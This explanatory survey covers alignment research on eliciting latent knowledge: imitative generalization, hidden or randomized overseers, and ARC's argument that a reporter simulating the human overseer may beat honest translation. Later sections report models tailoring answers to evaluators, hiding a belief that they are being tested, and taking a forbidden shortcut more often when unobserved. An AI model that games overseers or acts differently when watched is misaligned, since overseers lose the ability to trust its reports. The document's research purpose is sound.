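A few pages cannot hold what a large network learns from billions of examples. Christiano proposes letting z grow to the size of a library and giving people help in using it. Two AI systems could debate what to predict about a question if everything in z were true, quoting the relevant passages, and the judge would read only those passages. If z were too long to write down, another network could produce any part of it on request, preferably as a tree of summaries that readers could expand for more detail.

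Searching for such a document is hard because text provides no gradient to follow. Christiano suggested having people demonstrate how to improve a draft and training a network to imitate them. Searching among the drafts this network could produce might be easier than searching through all possible texts. The search would have to be nearly as easy as ordinary training, or developers would have a strong reason to skip it.

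People also have to judge how plausible the whole library is. Readers objected that people are bad at assigning prior probabilities even to simple claims, which is one reason science relies on experiments. Barnes answered that nobody has a better prior than the considered judgment of people with AI help. If they decided a network's built-in preferences were better than their own, they could adopt those instead. She added that people only need to judge whether a change makes z more or less plausible. She did not know how serious the problem would be in practice.

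Geoffrey Irving examined it further in 2022, with Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger. If z contains 1,000 independent claims and each is 99% certain, the probability that they are all true is about 1 in 23,000. Real claims depend on each other, so a judge has to know how they are connected, but a person can hold only a few in mind at a time. It would help if z divided into small groups of related claims, with each group independent of the others.

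Irving gave a reason to doubt that a z generated by a neural network would divide this way. Such networks typically turn points in a smooth internal space into sentences, and neighbouring points produce nearly identical ones. One could start from "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" and move in tiny steps until the sentence was "Ripe tomatoes are usually red". Each sentence would almost certainly be true if the one before it was, but the first and last are unrelated. There is therefore no natural place to separate the sentences into groups, and multiplying their probabilities would count the same claim repeatedly.

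Irving considered whether a judge could work out the probability that a whole set of claims is true from the probabilities of small groups of those claims. This fails in general. Suppose three claims about the next roll of a four-sided die are that it will be 1 or 2, that it will be 1 or 3, and that it will be 1 or 4. Each has a probability of one half, each pair has a one-in-four chance of being true together, and so do all three. If the last claim is instead "it will be 2 or 3", every single claim and every pair has the same probability as before, but the three can no longer all be true. Similar examples exist for groups of any size.

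A judge who checks only small groups could therefore accept a z that contradicts itself as a whole, and a dishonest debater could lead her to it by citing plausible groups. A learned model of her judgments would make the same mistake, and the search would favor documents that benefit from it. The method needs either a form of z that cannot contain such contradictions or an assurance that an honest debater can always expose them briefly.

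### A description nobody understands

Some knowledge may take too many words to write down. Barnes told AXRP that writing out everything AlphaFold has learned about predicting the shapes of proteins would be hopelessly inefficient, and that people would not understand the result. The search might instead settle on a much shorter instruction to copy the output of a large neural network. People who followed it would predict the data as well as the network does, but they would know no more than before about whether to trust the network on new questions.

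The prior is supposed to penalize this instruction so heavily that any description exposing some of the network's structure will score better. Barnes thought this might be possible but was confused about how to represent z so that such descriptions would be available.

Her main suggestion was a z that combines a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". Developers could train the network and its notes together. A blind person with only text to work from would have to label a photo by doing arithmetic on its pixels, but with an annotated network they could check whether the detectors for ears, tail and fluffy coat had responded.

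The notes have to be right, but testing them against the data reveals only some errors. If the notes described two ear detectors as detecting boats and aeroplanes, people would mislabel the dogs. But if a note described the snow detector as a husky detector, people would still label everything in D correctly. That error could be caught only through the prior, by someone who understood the network well enough to notice that the supposed husky detector responded strongly to snow and not at all to ears or fur. Barnes therefore saw the method as close to "microscope AI", the researcher Chris Olah's idea of reading out what a network has learned and using that knowledge without relying on the network itself. Both depend on interpretability research, the study of how networks compute their outputs.

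Christiano came to a similar view. He first imagined a large z that a separate network would write out, but later gave up on this and concluded that a z able to compete with an ordinary trained network would have to look a lot like that network's weights. He conceded that the plan might in some sense just reframe the original problem. Irving also thought z would probably end up as weights.

If so, people need something to convert the network's calculations into terms they understand. If they use another trained network for this, that network is a reporter, and it brings back the tie that imitative generalization was meant to remove.

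Barnes told AXRP that she did not think she and her colleagues had a version that would work, only impractical versions that seemed to point in the right direction. Later work on eliciting latent knowledge has mostly used other approaches. The introduction to the 2026 paper by Friedl and colleagues mentions benchmarks, interpretability methods that predict a language model's beliefs, and systems designed to be honest, but no tests of imitative generalization.

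### A world model with no diamond in it

Christiano and colleagues at ARC argue that this approach can fail even if the search succeeds and people can use the resulting Bayes net fluently. They had hoped that the new net would add to the old one, for instance by explaining transistors while leaving "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. The search takes account of how plausible people find each change, but a large enough gain in predicting the footage can outweigh their doubts, so the net that scores best may have no variable for diamonds. An overseer who adopted it could predict the footage perfectly and still not know how to answer whether the diamond was in the room. This problem is called ontology mismatch, in which a learned world model lacks the concepts people use to ask their questions.

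The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules, is a small example. *Finding gliders in the game of life*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is about patterns of cells that reappear one square further along a diagonal every four steps. The rules contain no reference to gliders. With enough computing power, someone could use the rules to predict every future state of the grid, but she would have to recognize the pattern before she could report where the gliders were. ARC compares this task to finding "strawberry" in a model of quantum field theory.

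Gliders in the Game of Life are easy to find because people can see the cells. In a harder version from ARC's report, people see only the number of live cells in each thousand-by-thousand block and infer what objects must be moving around. They know one kind of object only as something that adds five to the count and travels diagonally. Even if they learned the rules for individual cells, they would still have to work out which arrangement of cells that object is.

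The report considers several kinds of mismatch:

- The AI's model may work at a lower level than human concepts, with atoms or vibrating strings in place of solid objects. ARC considers this a useful picture but unlikely in practice.
- It may work at a higher level, for example by predicting societies from principles about the spread of ideas that never refer to an individual's beliefs.
- It may be messy in a way that matches no level people would recognize. This worries ARC most, because large language models already contain a good deal of computation that nobody can interpret.

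Christiano had argued earlier in 2021 that people do not need to understand everything in the AI's model. If a model tracks bacteria and its users have no such concept, they will see Alice coughing for no apparent reason. He thought that things people cannot conceive of are dangerous only through consequences they can conceive of, so an honest account of those consequences would be enough. That reduces what people have to learn from z, but the consequences must still appear in z in some recognizable form, so a z without diamonds is not enough.

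ARC does not regard the position as hopeless. It imagines that aliens simulating our universe gave us the program, a machine to run it, and a way of watching ourselves in it. Working out the program from scratch might have taken tens of thousands of years, but matching its parts to familiar objects might take only a few, and the right match might be obvious once someone found it. Christiano and colleagues wanted to explain how people would recognize a correct match for any model, but they could not. Even a person with the best Bayes net in the world would need a reporter to connect it to her concepts, and a naive search for a reporter could again produce a human simulator.

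ARC still listed imitative generalization among the techniques it would combine with others, including as a way to recover a translator from inside a bad reporter, but it was unsure whether anyone could get the method to work. Christiano also suggested a narrower use, in which developers would leave the AI's world model as it is and apply the human prior only to the dictionary c that connects it to human concepts. People would then judge whether a proposed translation made sense, and the number of parameters it needed would matter less. He thought people might be able to read at least part of the dictionary, since one side of it consists of human concepts. Any part that had to remain a neural network would be as hard to judge as an opaque z.

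## The case for random or undisclosed overseers

Developers can also make an overseer hard to predict without making anyone better informed, by using several ordinary overseers and hiding who they are or which one will judge an answer. An answer tailored to one overseer's mistakes may then fail with another, while a true answer does reasonably well with all of them. This method requires overseers who make different mistakes, but not honest AI assistants or a readable world model.

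### What the model doesn't know

There are three ways to hide an overseer, and each leaves the model ignorant of something different.

Developers can pick one overseer at random from a pool for each question, after the model has answered. Even if the model can simulate every overseer in the pool perfectly, it can't predict which one will judge its answer. More training doesn't help, because the draw hasn't happened yet when the model answers.

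With an undisclosed pool, developers never tell the model who the overseers are or how they judge. But the pool stays the same from one question to the next, so the model can gradually learn about it from the labels.

Developers can hold out an overseer by keeping data about it out of the predictor's training. As far as possible, Christiano and colleagues would train some reporters on data left out of the predictor's training, so that the predictor could not confidently predict what human evaluators could do. For example, the SmartVault's hidden second camera makes simulation little harder if the predictor can forecast its footage. If the predictor was never trained on that footage, the reporter has to work out what a camera in some unknown place would have recorded. To do that, it must first find the theft in the predictor's state, which is most of what an honest answer requires.

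### Five overseers

Suppose five overseers judge yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong on 20% of them, independently of the others. A simulator can predict every overseer's errors perfectly, while an honest reporter always gives the true answer. If the overseer's identity is disclosed in advance, the simulator matches all of that overseer's labels and the honest reporter matches 80%, so simulation has a 20-point advantage.

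Now let developers draw one of the five in secret. The honest reporter still matches 80% of the labels. The simulator does best by giving the answer that most of the five would give, which differs from the true answer only when at least three of them are wrong. If exactly three are wrong, the false answer matches the drawn overseer 60% of the time and the true answer 40%, an advantage of 20 points. Adding up the cases:

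three wrong: 5.12% of questions × 0.2 = 1.02 points

four wrong: 0.64% of questions × 0.6 = 0.38 points

five wrong: 0.03% of questions × 1 = 0.03 points

Simulating the overseer now gains only about 1.4 points. The simulator also does less harm, because it gives a false answer on 5.8% of questions instead of 20%.

The gain shrinks more slowly if the reporter gives probabilities and developers score them by squared loss, the square of the difference between the probability and what happened. Let q be the error rate and k the number of overseers in the pool. An honest reporter that knows only the error rate always gives the true answer a probability of 1 − q, and its average loss is q(1 − q). The simulator gives each answer the share of the pool that would choose it. Its advantage is the variance of that share from question to question, and averaging k independent errors divides the variance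 by k:

gain from simulation = q(1 − q)/k

The gain is 0.16 with one overseer and 0.032 with five. Five overseers therefore cut it to a fifth, compared with about a fourteenth when counting right and wrong answers. The reduction is smaller here because the simulator can also gain from mistakes that only a minority of overseers would make. If two of the five would err on a question, it would still answer truthfully but could lower its confidence.

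The same gain can be measured in bits, as in Christiano's two-process scheme, where the honest model led by 1,000 bits. Against a known overseer who errs 20% of the time, a simulator saves about 0.72 bits per question and closes that gap in about 1,400 questions. Against an overseer drawn secretly from a pool of five, it saves about 0.17 bits per question and needs about 5,800. The simulator must also describe five people's mistakes instead of one person's, which helps the honest model a little more. But that lead is fixed and the simulator's savings grow with every label, so the pool only delays the point at which the simulator overtakes the honest model. ARC's examples of how many labels an honest reporter might need began at 10,000, which is more than either figure.

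Under squared loss, training on the average of all five overseers' verdicts on each question gives the same gain, 0.032, as training on the verdict of one overseer drawn at random. The random draw adds noise to each label but leaves the average unchanged. This is an argument for the draw, since it gives the model the same incentives as a panel but needs only one judge per question. It also means the model learns to predict the panel's average opinion.

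### Mistakes that the whole pool makes

Independent errors are the best case. Suppose all the overseers are wrong together on 5% of questions and err independently, as before, on the other 95%. The table shows the simulator's advantage over the honest reporter for different pool sizes.

| Overseers in the pool | Accuracy, independent errors | Accuracy, 5% shared errors | Squared loss, independent errors | Squared loss, 5% shared errors |
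|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points | 24 points | 0.160 | 0.182 |
| 3 | 4.0 points | 8.8 points | 0.053 | 0.081 |
| 5 | 1.4 points | 6.4 points | 0.032 | 0.061 |
| 11 | 0.1 points | 5.1 points | 0.015 | 0.044 |
| No limit | 0 | 5 points | 0 | 0.030 |

Adding overseers removes the gain from copying individual mistakes but not the gain from copying mistakes the overseers share. With five overseers, shared mistakes already account for half of the advantage in squared loss, although they affect only one question in twenty.

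The simulator's remaining gain matters when developers also penalize simulators for their size or running time. Suppose the penalty favours the honest reporter by 0.05 on this scale. Against one known overseer, the simulator gains 0.16 and training selects it. A hidden pool of five overseers with independent errors reduces the gain to 0.032, so training selects the honest reporter. With the shared errors, the gain is 0.061 and training selects the simulator. Developers could reverse this by enlarging the pool to eight. If the penalty were worth only 0.03, no pool would be large enough, because the shared errors would keep the gain above that level.

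Drawing the overseer at random also doesn't break the tie between the two reporters when the labels are perfect, however many overseers there are. The transistor attack would fool all five of them, and a reporter that predicts any of them would make the same mistake. Hiding the overseer therefore helps only with label errors on which overseers differ. A supporter would choose a pool of people with different training, equipment and information, perhaps along with AI systems from different developers, though how much the errors of real supervisors overlap is an empirical question.

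### Lenders with secret rules

Economists and computer scientists have studied a similar problem called strategic classification. For example, a bank uses a rule to decide who gets a loan, and applicants try to pass by changing what the bank sees, for instance by opening credit cards they don't need. The bank can publish its rule, hide it, or choose among several rules at random. The rule corresponds to the overseer and the applicant to the model.

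*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) analyses the closest match to drawing an overseer at random from a known pool. A bank publishes a set of rules and their probabilities, then draws a rule at random for each applicant. Applicants weigh their average chance of approval against the cost of changing their application. Suppose approval is worth 1 to an applicant whom rules A and B would both reject, and fooling each rule costs 0.6. If the bank always uses A, the applicant gains 0.4 by fooling it. If the bank tosses a coin, fooling one rule brings 0.5 on average at a cost of 0.6, and fooling both brings 1 at a cost of 1.2. Even an applicant who knows both rules perfectly should then leave the application alone. But if a single change costing 0.6 fooled both rules, the coin toss would deter nobody.

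Geary and Gouk's general result is similar. The best lottery is never less accurate than the best single rule, because a lottery can put all its weight on one rule. It is strictly more accurate if even the best single rule makes some mistakes and two rules tie for best, with no response that is ideal against both. For overseers, the effort of fooling a rule corresponds to the parameters and computation needed to simulate one person. A simulator needs these for every member of the pool, but each member judges only some of the answers.

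The lottery works only if the bank sticks to it. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) proves that, in many natural cases with a single feature, the bank would do better to depart from any lottery that is more accurate than the best fixed rule. Developers could face the same temptation. If one overseer is better than the rest, they will want to send her the important questions, and a model that can recognize an important question will then know who will judge it. The paper proposes adding noise to what the decision-maker can see, for example by restricting the kinds of information available. This would bind the developers, but overseers with less evidence make more mistakes.

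An undisclosed overseer corresponds to a single secret rule rather than a random one, and the evidence on secret rules is less favourable. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) define the price of opacity as a bank's error rate when loan applicants have to guess its rule, minus its error rate when they know it. They argue that applicants still try to pass when the rule is secret, by learning it from the results of people they know, as happened when volunteers in Germany pooled their records to reverse-engineer the SCHUFA credit score.

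Ghalme and colleagues used 20,222 loan records from the lending site Prosper to test the effect of secrecy on a rule designed to withstand gaming by applicants who know it. Secrecy reduced the bank's accuracy by about 9% when each applicant had only a few examples to learn from, and by about 4% when each had 4,096. Small errors in applicants' guesses had large effects because applicants who adjust their records stop just past where they believe the threshold is. If they place it slightly too low, many of them fall short. Secrecy can also improve accuracy when applicants' misunderstandings happen to cancel out the bank's own mistakes.

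Much of this harm wouldn't carry over to a reporter. A robust lending rule sets a higher bar to allow for gaming, so even creditworthy applicants must adjust their records and need to know by how much. An honest reporter can say that the diamond is gone without knowing who is judging. But it does need to know what the question means and how certain it should be before answering "yes". If developers hide these along with the overseer's identity, they will penalize honest answers too.

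In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024), the bank can disclose part of its rule by announcing a set of possible rules that includes the real one. Applicants use their prior beliefs to judge how likely each rule is. In a small example, two-thirds of applicants deserve approval, and looking deserving costs the others 0.75 of what approval is worth to them. If the bank announces that it approves everyone who looks deserving, the undeserving applicants all make themselves look deserving, and the bank decides only two-thirds of cases correctly. If it instead announces that it uses either this rule or one that rejects everybody, undeserving applicants who put less than a three-in-four chance on the lenient rule won't try to look deserving. Deserving applicants still pass without doing anything, so every decision is correct. Developers could copy this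 by publishing the standard for a good answer while hiding who applies it and what evidence they have.

### What the labels teach

Keeping the pool of overseers undisclosed does not keep their judgments secret, because developers have to use their verdicts for training. Suppose the overseers approve a certain kind of false answer 60% of the time and the true answer 40% of the time. After about a hundred labels on such questions, an estimate of the approval rate is typically off by only about five points, which is usually accurate enough to show that the false answer does better. The model does not need to identify any of the overseers, because a simulator of a hidden pool can use only the pool's average.

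For the same reason, hiding the pool from the model at the start doesn't change where training ends. The reporter with the lowest loss predicts the pool's average either way, and secrecy only affects how many labels the model needs to find it. Held-out overseers have the same weakness once developers train on their labels. Even with no data about these five, the predictor will have learned a lot about people in general, including how they misread a video. Developers can therefore hide an overseer's special equipment or private information better than the mistakes she shares with everyone else.

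Secretly replacing the overseers from time to time could backfire. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study a bank that changes its rule as it learns, while applicants see only past rules and respond to a weighted average of them. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much weight applicants give older rules. At γ = 0.9, the latest rule eventually gets about 10% of the weight, the one before it 9%, and so on. Compared with announcing the current rule, hiding it can multiply the bank's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), which is ten in this case. This is a worst case, in which an adversary chooses the applicants and the bank cannot randomize. Shao and colleagues identify a second possible multiplier, the number of different applicants who can make themselves look identical.

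A model trained on labels from changing overseers would also reflect a mixture of past overseers. If developers have just replaced a careless overseer with a careful one, the model may keep giving answers that suited the careless one until enough new labels arrive. The developers have hidden the overseer from the model, but they cannot easily tell which overseer it expects.

### When the context gives the judge away

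The calculation for a random draw assumes that the question doesn't reveal who will judge it. Suppose the model can identify the judge on 30% of questions and has no clue on the rest. With five overseers whose errors are independent, simulating the judge gains the model 20 points on the questions where it knows who that is and 1.4 on the others. The average gain is about 7 points, so partial leaks undo much of the benefit of choosing the overseer at random.

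Developers can easily reveal an overseer's identity by accident. If chemists judge the chemistry questions, the topic identifies the judge. Developers can prevent this by drawing judges from the whole pool regardless of topic, but then people who know no chemistry will judge some chemistry answers and make mistakes that chemists wouldn't. Instructions written by one overseer may carry her style, and an automated grader may favour a recognizable format. In the arithmetic experiment by Harris and colleagues, some models fitted their answers to the evaluator when given only a description of it in the prompt.

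Recent models also look for such clues without anyone pointing them out. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) defines "metagaming" as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task's scenario. OpenAI found that this reasoning grew during the training of o3 and later models, in games and ordinary capability tests as well as alignment tests, so it isn't simply a reaction to scenarios that look like traps.

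A model may also hold such a belief without expressing it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic describe a way to check this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). They train one copy of a language model to describe the model's internal state in words, and another to reconstruct the state from the description. If the reconstruction is good, the description must have captured much of the state. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was in a test but didn't mention it. They also included traits of the user that the model could infer from the context, such as gender or occupation. An overseer who writes her own questions may reveal herself in the same way.

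This belief can affect what a model does. The LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs in one environment, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely changed the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result tentative. It comes from a couple of days' work and one variation, which the author chose because it seemed the most telling.

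Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 point in a similar direction. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that investigators used interpretability tools to look for signs that the model believed it was being tested and let that belief influence a choice. They found such signs in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't show how, or how much, the belief changed the model's behaviour.

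None of these studies measured whether a model can recognize which of five people will mark its answer, which is harder than recognizing a test. They do show that models pay attention to the circumstances in which they are judged, as they would need to do to exploit a leak about the overseer. If developers draw the overseer's name after the model answers, without regard to the question, the method remains safe because the model has no clue to find.

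Developers who rely on secrecy also need to notice when it has failed, and this may be getting harder. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarizes the institute's pre-release tests of AI models. It covers monitors, often AI systems themselves, that review an agent's actions and written reasoning in order to stop it before it does harm. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. They study the monitoring of agents in general and don't test hidden overseers.

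### Overseers kept for audits

The most secure secret overseer is one whose verdicts never enter training. Developers train the model on one group's labels and use another group only to check the result. The model receives no signal from the second group, so it cannot learn their average verdict. ARC proposes similar experiments, in which researchers would train a reporter on deliberately weaker data and then test it against overseers held out from training.

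Such an audit can be quick. If a simulator of the training overseers gives, on 5% of questions, a wrong answer that the auditors would catch, then 59 randomly chosen questions give a 95% chance of catching at least one, and 90 questions give 99%. The audit only finds errors that the auditors can see, so it misses mistakes they share with the training overseers. It may show that the model is a simulator, but it does not push training toward producing anything else.

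Developers will want to act on failed audits, which gradually turns the auditors into trainers. Suppose training always produces simulators, and each has a 5% chance of passing the audit. If developers discard every model that fails and try again, there is a 64% chance that a simulator will pass within 20 attempts. If they instead train the model on the answers that failed, the auditors' judgments become training labels. New auditors would restore the secrecy, as long as developers could keep finding people who make different mistakes from the previous auditors.

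ARC would train a variety of reporters instead of averaging the overseers, some on the labels of different people and some on a small amount of very careful data. It would treat a plan as suspect if any reporter flagged tampering. This preserves knowledge that pooling the labels would lose. If only one overseer in five can detect a certain kind of tampering, a reporter trained on labels from randomly drawn overseers learns that the pool usually calls such plans safe, but one trained only on that overseer's labels learns to flag them.

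Christiano and colleagues argue that a reporter that goes wrong on unfamiliar plans is most likely doing something like simulating a human, so a warning that no human would have given deserves attention even if only one reporter gives it. They add that the argument fails if training rewards any reporter for raising alarms or for differing from the rest. Developers would also have to accept more false alarms. If five reporters each wrongly object to 2% of sound plans, independently of one another, together they will block almost 10%.

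## The case that simulating the overseer stays cheaper

Developers make an overseer harder to simulate when they strengthen or hide her. But they also keep building larger predictors, and a translator has to interpret the predictor, while a simulator mostly has to model the overseer. If the predictor becomes a million times larger and the overseer changes little, matching the labels by simulating her may end up taking less computation than translating, however hard developers made simulation at first.

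Most of the detailed arguments for this view come from Christiano and colleagues, who also proposed many of the remedies. They play a game in which a builder suggests a training method and a breaker describes a predictor for which that method would produce a simulator of the overseer. The breaker needs only one possible example, even an unlikely one.

### Two costs that depend on different things

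A simulator's description doesn't get longer as the predictor grows, because it mostly describes how a person models the world. A translator's description has to specify where each human concept is in the predictor, and that may take more bits as the predictor grows.

Suppose someone asks how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents solid objects, the translator needs rules for telling which objects are people. If it represents molecules, the translator also needs rules for telling which molecules make up an object, and if it represents atoms or quantum fields, the translator needs even more rules. The simulator is the same in every case because it counts the people a human would see in the footage. ARC concedes that the example is unrealistic and that physics has a limited number of layers, but it expects other differences between human and AI concepts to have the same effect.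 It also thinks that translation may already be complex for existing neural networks.

Developers could try to keep the translator small by training it to answer a single question, such as whether the diamond is in the room. It would need only a few concepts, while a simulator would still need most of its model of the person, since almost anything might affect what she believes about the diamond. One trustworthy answer would be useful because developers could require a general reporter to agree with it. But narrowing the question only shrinks the translator by some factor. In a large enough predictor, finding even one concept may take more bits than describing a person.

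A similar argument applies to answering cost. Suppose that one run of the predictor takes P operations, that translating an answer takes 0.1% as many, and that simulating an unaided person takes a billion, whatever the size of the predictor. The two reporters cost the same when

0.001 × P = 10^9, so P = 10^12

Translation and simulation take equal computation at the crossover size. Translation takes a tenth as much as simulation for a predictor ten times smaller, and ten times as much for one ten times larger. Lowering the percentage of the predictor's computation that translation takes only moves the crossover. If translation took a millionth, simulation would still take less computation for predictors that use more than 10^15 operations.

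The argument depends heavily on translation taking a constant share of the predictor's computation. If the number of operations translation needs grew with the square root of P, it would be only a million at P = 10^12 and would not reach a billion until P = 10^18. The sceptics assume that translation grows in proportion to the predictor, and ARC's reason is that almost any question about a network of 10^13 variables might involve looking at a great many of them. ARC does not estimate where the crossover would fall for a real system, but it suspects that it could come late. As a caricature, it imagines a method that works for tidy predictors of up to a billion parameters and for messy, realistic ones of up to a trillion, because most of a real system's parameters would not belong to a single model of the world.

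ARC has relied on this argument to reject other proposals too. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes the main ideas among the 197 entries to a contest it ran for solutions in early 2022. Some entrants wanted to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, since a simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same. But a simulator could use that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider consistent with the footage. If simulation is much simpler and faster than translation, this randomized version is too. These entries received honourable mentions instead of full prizes because they did not overcome a counterexample ARC had already published.

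Christiano had compared the two reporters earlier in 2021, in the text that defines them formally. Both need the AI's picture of the world, so the simulator is shorter if the human's picture, which only it adds, takes fewer bits than the dictionary c, which only the translator adds. Christiano expected the human's picture to take few bits because people arrive at it roughly by looking for simple accounts that fit ordinary experience, and because it has to agree with the AI's picture about ordinary events. He saw no similar reason for the dictionary to be short, and he did not think the refund from his two-process scheme would solve the problem. On the other hand, the AI's picture and the dictionary together largely determine the human's picture, so including the dictionary might reduce the bits needed elsewhere. Christiano called his argument shaky and wanted to test it on concrete examples.

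### Cells and objects

The Game of Life is such an example. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are, and all other cells are dead at the next step. ARC's predictor uses these rules. It starts with a probability for each possible history of the grid, discards the histories that conflict with what people have observed, and uses the rest to forecast what people will observe next.

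The people in this world still see only block-by-block counts of live cells. They explain these counts by imagining seven kinds of object. Active regions grow and shrink at random, and stable regions do not change. The other five, A to E, behave in regular ways. D is the glider, which an active region emits on 2% of steps. An E adds thirteen to the count, moves straight along the grid at twice the glider's speed, and appears on 0.1% of steps.

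Suppose someone asks how likely a D is to be at a certain place and time. The translator has a table of the cell pattern for each kind of object. It goes through the histories to which the predictor still gives some probability, checks each for a D's pattern at that place and time, and adds up the probabilities of the histories that contain it. The simulator takes the counts from each history, works out which objects a person would infer from them, and adds up the probabilities that she would give to a D.

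The two answers differ when the counts are misleading. In *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, an earlier version of the example, each count covers a hundred trillion cells, and people build thick walls of unchanging cells to protect a glider whose path matters to them. An adversary turns part of a wall into a churning region that regulates its own count, so it looks like solid wall in the counts. A simulator reports that the wall is intact, while a translator reports the churning region. The text also gives a reason to expect a simulator. A model that answers people's questions about its predictions has to learn both the real rules and the human way of describing the world, and simulation needs little beyond these.

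To compare the description lengths of the translator and the simulator, ARC first assumes that simple operations, such as extracting the counts, take few bits to describe. That leaves the translator's table of patterns and the simulator's rules for how objects behave. The table has to list every cell in an object, so it grows in proportion to the object's size. The rules hardly grow, because a larger object only needs a longer number in its rule. A rule for an object that adds 5,000 to the count takes about ten more bits than a rule for one that adds 5.

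Suppose, for illustration, that the simulator's rules and method of inference take 1,000 bits, and that the translator's table takes one bit for each grid square a pattern occupies. If the five regular kinds of object each fit in a box of 200 squares, the table also takes 1,000 bits, and the two reporters tie. If each needs a box of 100 by 100 squares, the table takes 50,000 bits, while the simulator's rules take about 1,050.

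This calculation assumes that the patterns have no regularities. A large object made of many copies of a small one, or one that a short program could generate, would need far fewer bits. ARC concludes only that translation could be the more complicated of the two, which is enough for the breaker's argument.

The same argument applies to the time each reporter takes to answer. Both go through every history that the predictor considers possible, so they differ only in the work they do per history. The translator compares the grid with the pattern cell by cell, so doubling the number of cells in the pattern doubles the time. The simulator checks the counts against every history of objects that a person would consider. ARC assumes that if the objects are larger, people see the world proportionally more coarsely, so the number of counts per object stays about the same. If a person considers a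 million histories of objects and each involves checking a hundred counts, the simulator needs 100 million steps however large the objects are, and the translator becomes slower once a pattern has more than 100 million cells.

The first weak point is ARC's assumption that the simulator can get the counts with little computation. Counting the live cells in a block means reading all of them, so the assumption is reasonable only because the predictor has already computed the counts for its forecast and the simulator can reuse them. The second is that the predictor doesn't need to look for gliders, since it can forecast the counts from the cells alone, so the translator has to find them itself.

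The translator may also not need to check every cell. If every lookalike differs from the object in at least a tenth of its cells, checking 100 random cells would miss the difference at most about once in 38,000 times. Checking 100 cells takes the same time whether the pattern has a thousand cells or a billion. The sceptics' claim therefore depends on there being objects that differ from their lookalikes in only a small fraction of their cells.

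### Work the predictor has already done

The estimate of a billion operations for simulating a person depends on her reasoning being easy to reproduce, which it may not be if she is good at her job. Suppose she can think of a million ways to tamper with the camera, and checking each one takes 10,000 operations. A simulator that checks them all needs 10 billion operations. The translator only has to read off the explanation that the predictor has already found. If the predictor uses 10^12 operations, the translator needs a billion, a tenth as many as the simulator.

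Christiano and colleagues thought that this advantage might last because it might grow with the predictor. A more capable predictor solves harder inference problems, and a simulator would have to solve them too to match it. The breaker replies that a simulator only has to do well on the training questions. If those never require a difficult search, the compute it needs is fixed again, so the builder has to supply questions that do require one.

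Reuse also requires the translator to locate the relevant facts. A person can find a name among a million in an alphabetical phone book in about twenty steps. If the predictor keeps its facts in a similar order, the number of steps needed to look one up might barely grow as the facts multiply. But the Alignment Research Center describes a predictor that keeps a list of claims about the world in its own language, where a claim's position depends on what the predictor happened to detect first. A translator might then have to read much of the list for every question.

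ARC also tried penalizing a reporter for all the computation it depends on in the predictor, including any it reuses. A simulator needs the forecast footage, which the predictor works out last, while a translator needs only the computation up to the point where the predictor has worked out that a thief will take the diamond. But the predictor may sometimes work out what a person will believe before it works out what is true. For example, a thief might disable the camera first and decide later whether to steal anything. A reporter that answered as soon as the camera was disabled would depend on less computation than the translator, and it would say that the diamond is safe.

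### Overseers that grow with the predictor

The sceptics' other premise, that the overseer stays the same size, is false if she has AI assistants that improve along with the predictor. The table compares three overseers, again with invented figures. Translation takes 0.1% of the predictor's computation, as before. Simulating the first overseer, who has no assistance, takes a billion operations. The second has a fixed amount of assistance, and simulating her takes a hundred times as much computation. The third has assistance that grows with the predictor, so simulating her takes a billion operations plus 1% of the predictor's computation.

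| Predictor's computation | Translator | Simulator, no assistance | Simulator, fixed assistance | Simulator, growing assistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^10 | 10^7 | 10^9 | 10^11 | about 10^9 |
| 10^12 | 10^9 | 10^9 | 10^11 | about 10^10 |
| 10^14 | 10^11 | 10^9 | 10^11 | about 10^12 |
| 10^16 | 10^13 | 10^9 | 10^11 | about 10^14 |

A fixed amount of assistance only moves the crossover from 10^12 to 10^14. Assistance that keeps growing removes the crossover, as long as simulating the assistants takes more than 0.1% of the predictor's computation. That condition may not hold if the simulator can guess the assistants' conclusions.

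Christiano's earlier text draws a similar distinction for overseers who gather better evidence. Even a very capable AI assistant might do little more than build smaller and smaller cameras, so its growing ability might not make the evidence much more complicated. Christiano guessed that better observation would either make the sensors impossible to fool or give honest answers only a modest, constant advantage.

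Many contest entrants suggested some form of AI assistance, but the Alignment Research Center (ARC) did not think this settled the matter. The simulator ARC has in mind already reproduces the limit of a long process in which AI helps people train a better AI, which helps them train the next. ARC accepts that such a simulator might be too slow or too complicated for training to select, or might even answer every question correctly. But it asks for an argument about where the complexity comes from and why a simulator could not match the training labels without it.

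Another idea was to train on the judgments of increasingly careful overseers, numbered 1 to N, and hope the model would extrapolate to the truth. ARC objects that the model might extrapolate only as far as a somewhat better overseer, number M. If simulating M is simpler and faster than translating, nothing in training favours the translator, and M may still miss some kinds of tampering. Labelling each judgment with the overseer's number does not help much. The model would learn how judgments depend on the number, but its answers for a number that never occurred in training could be anything.

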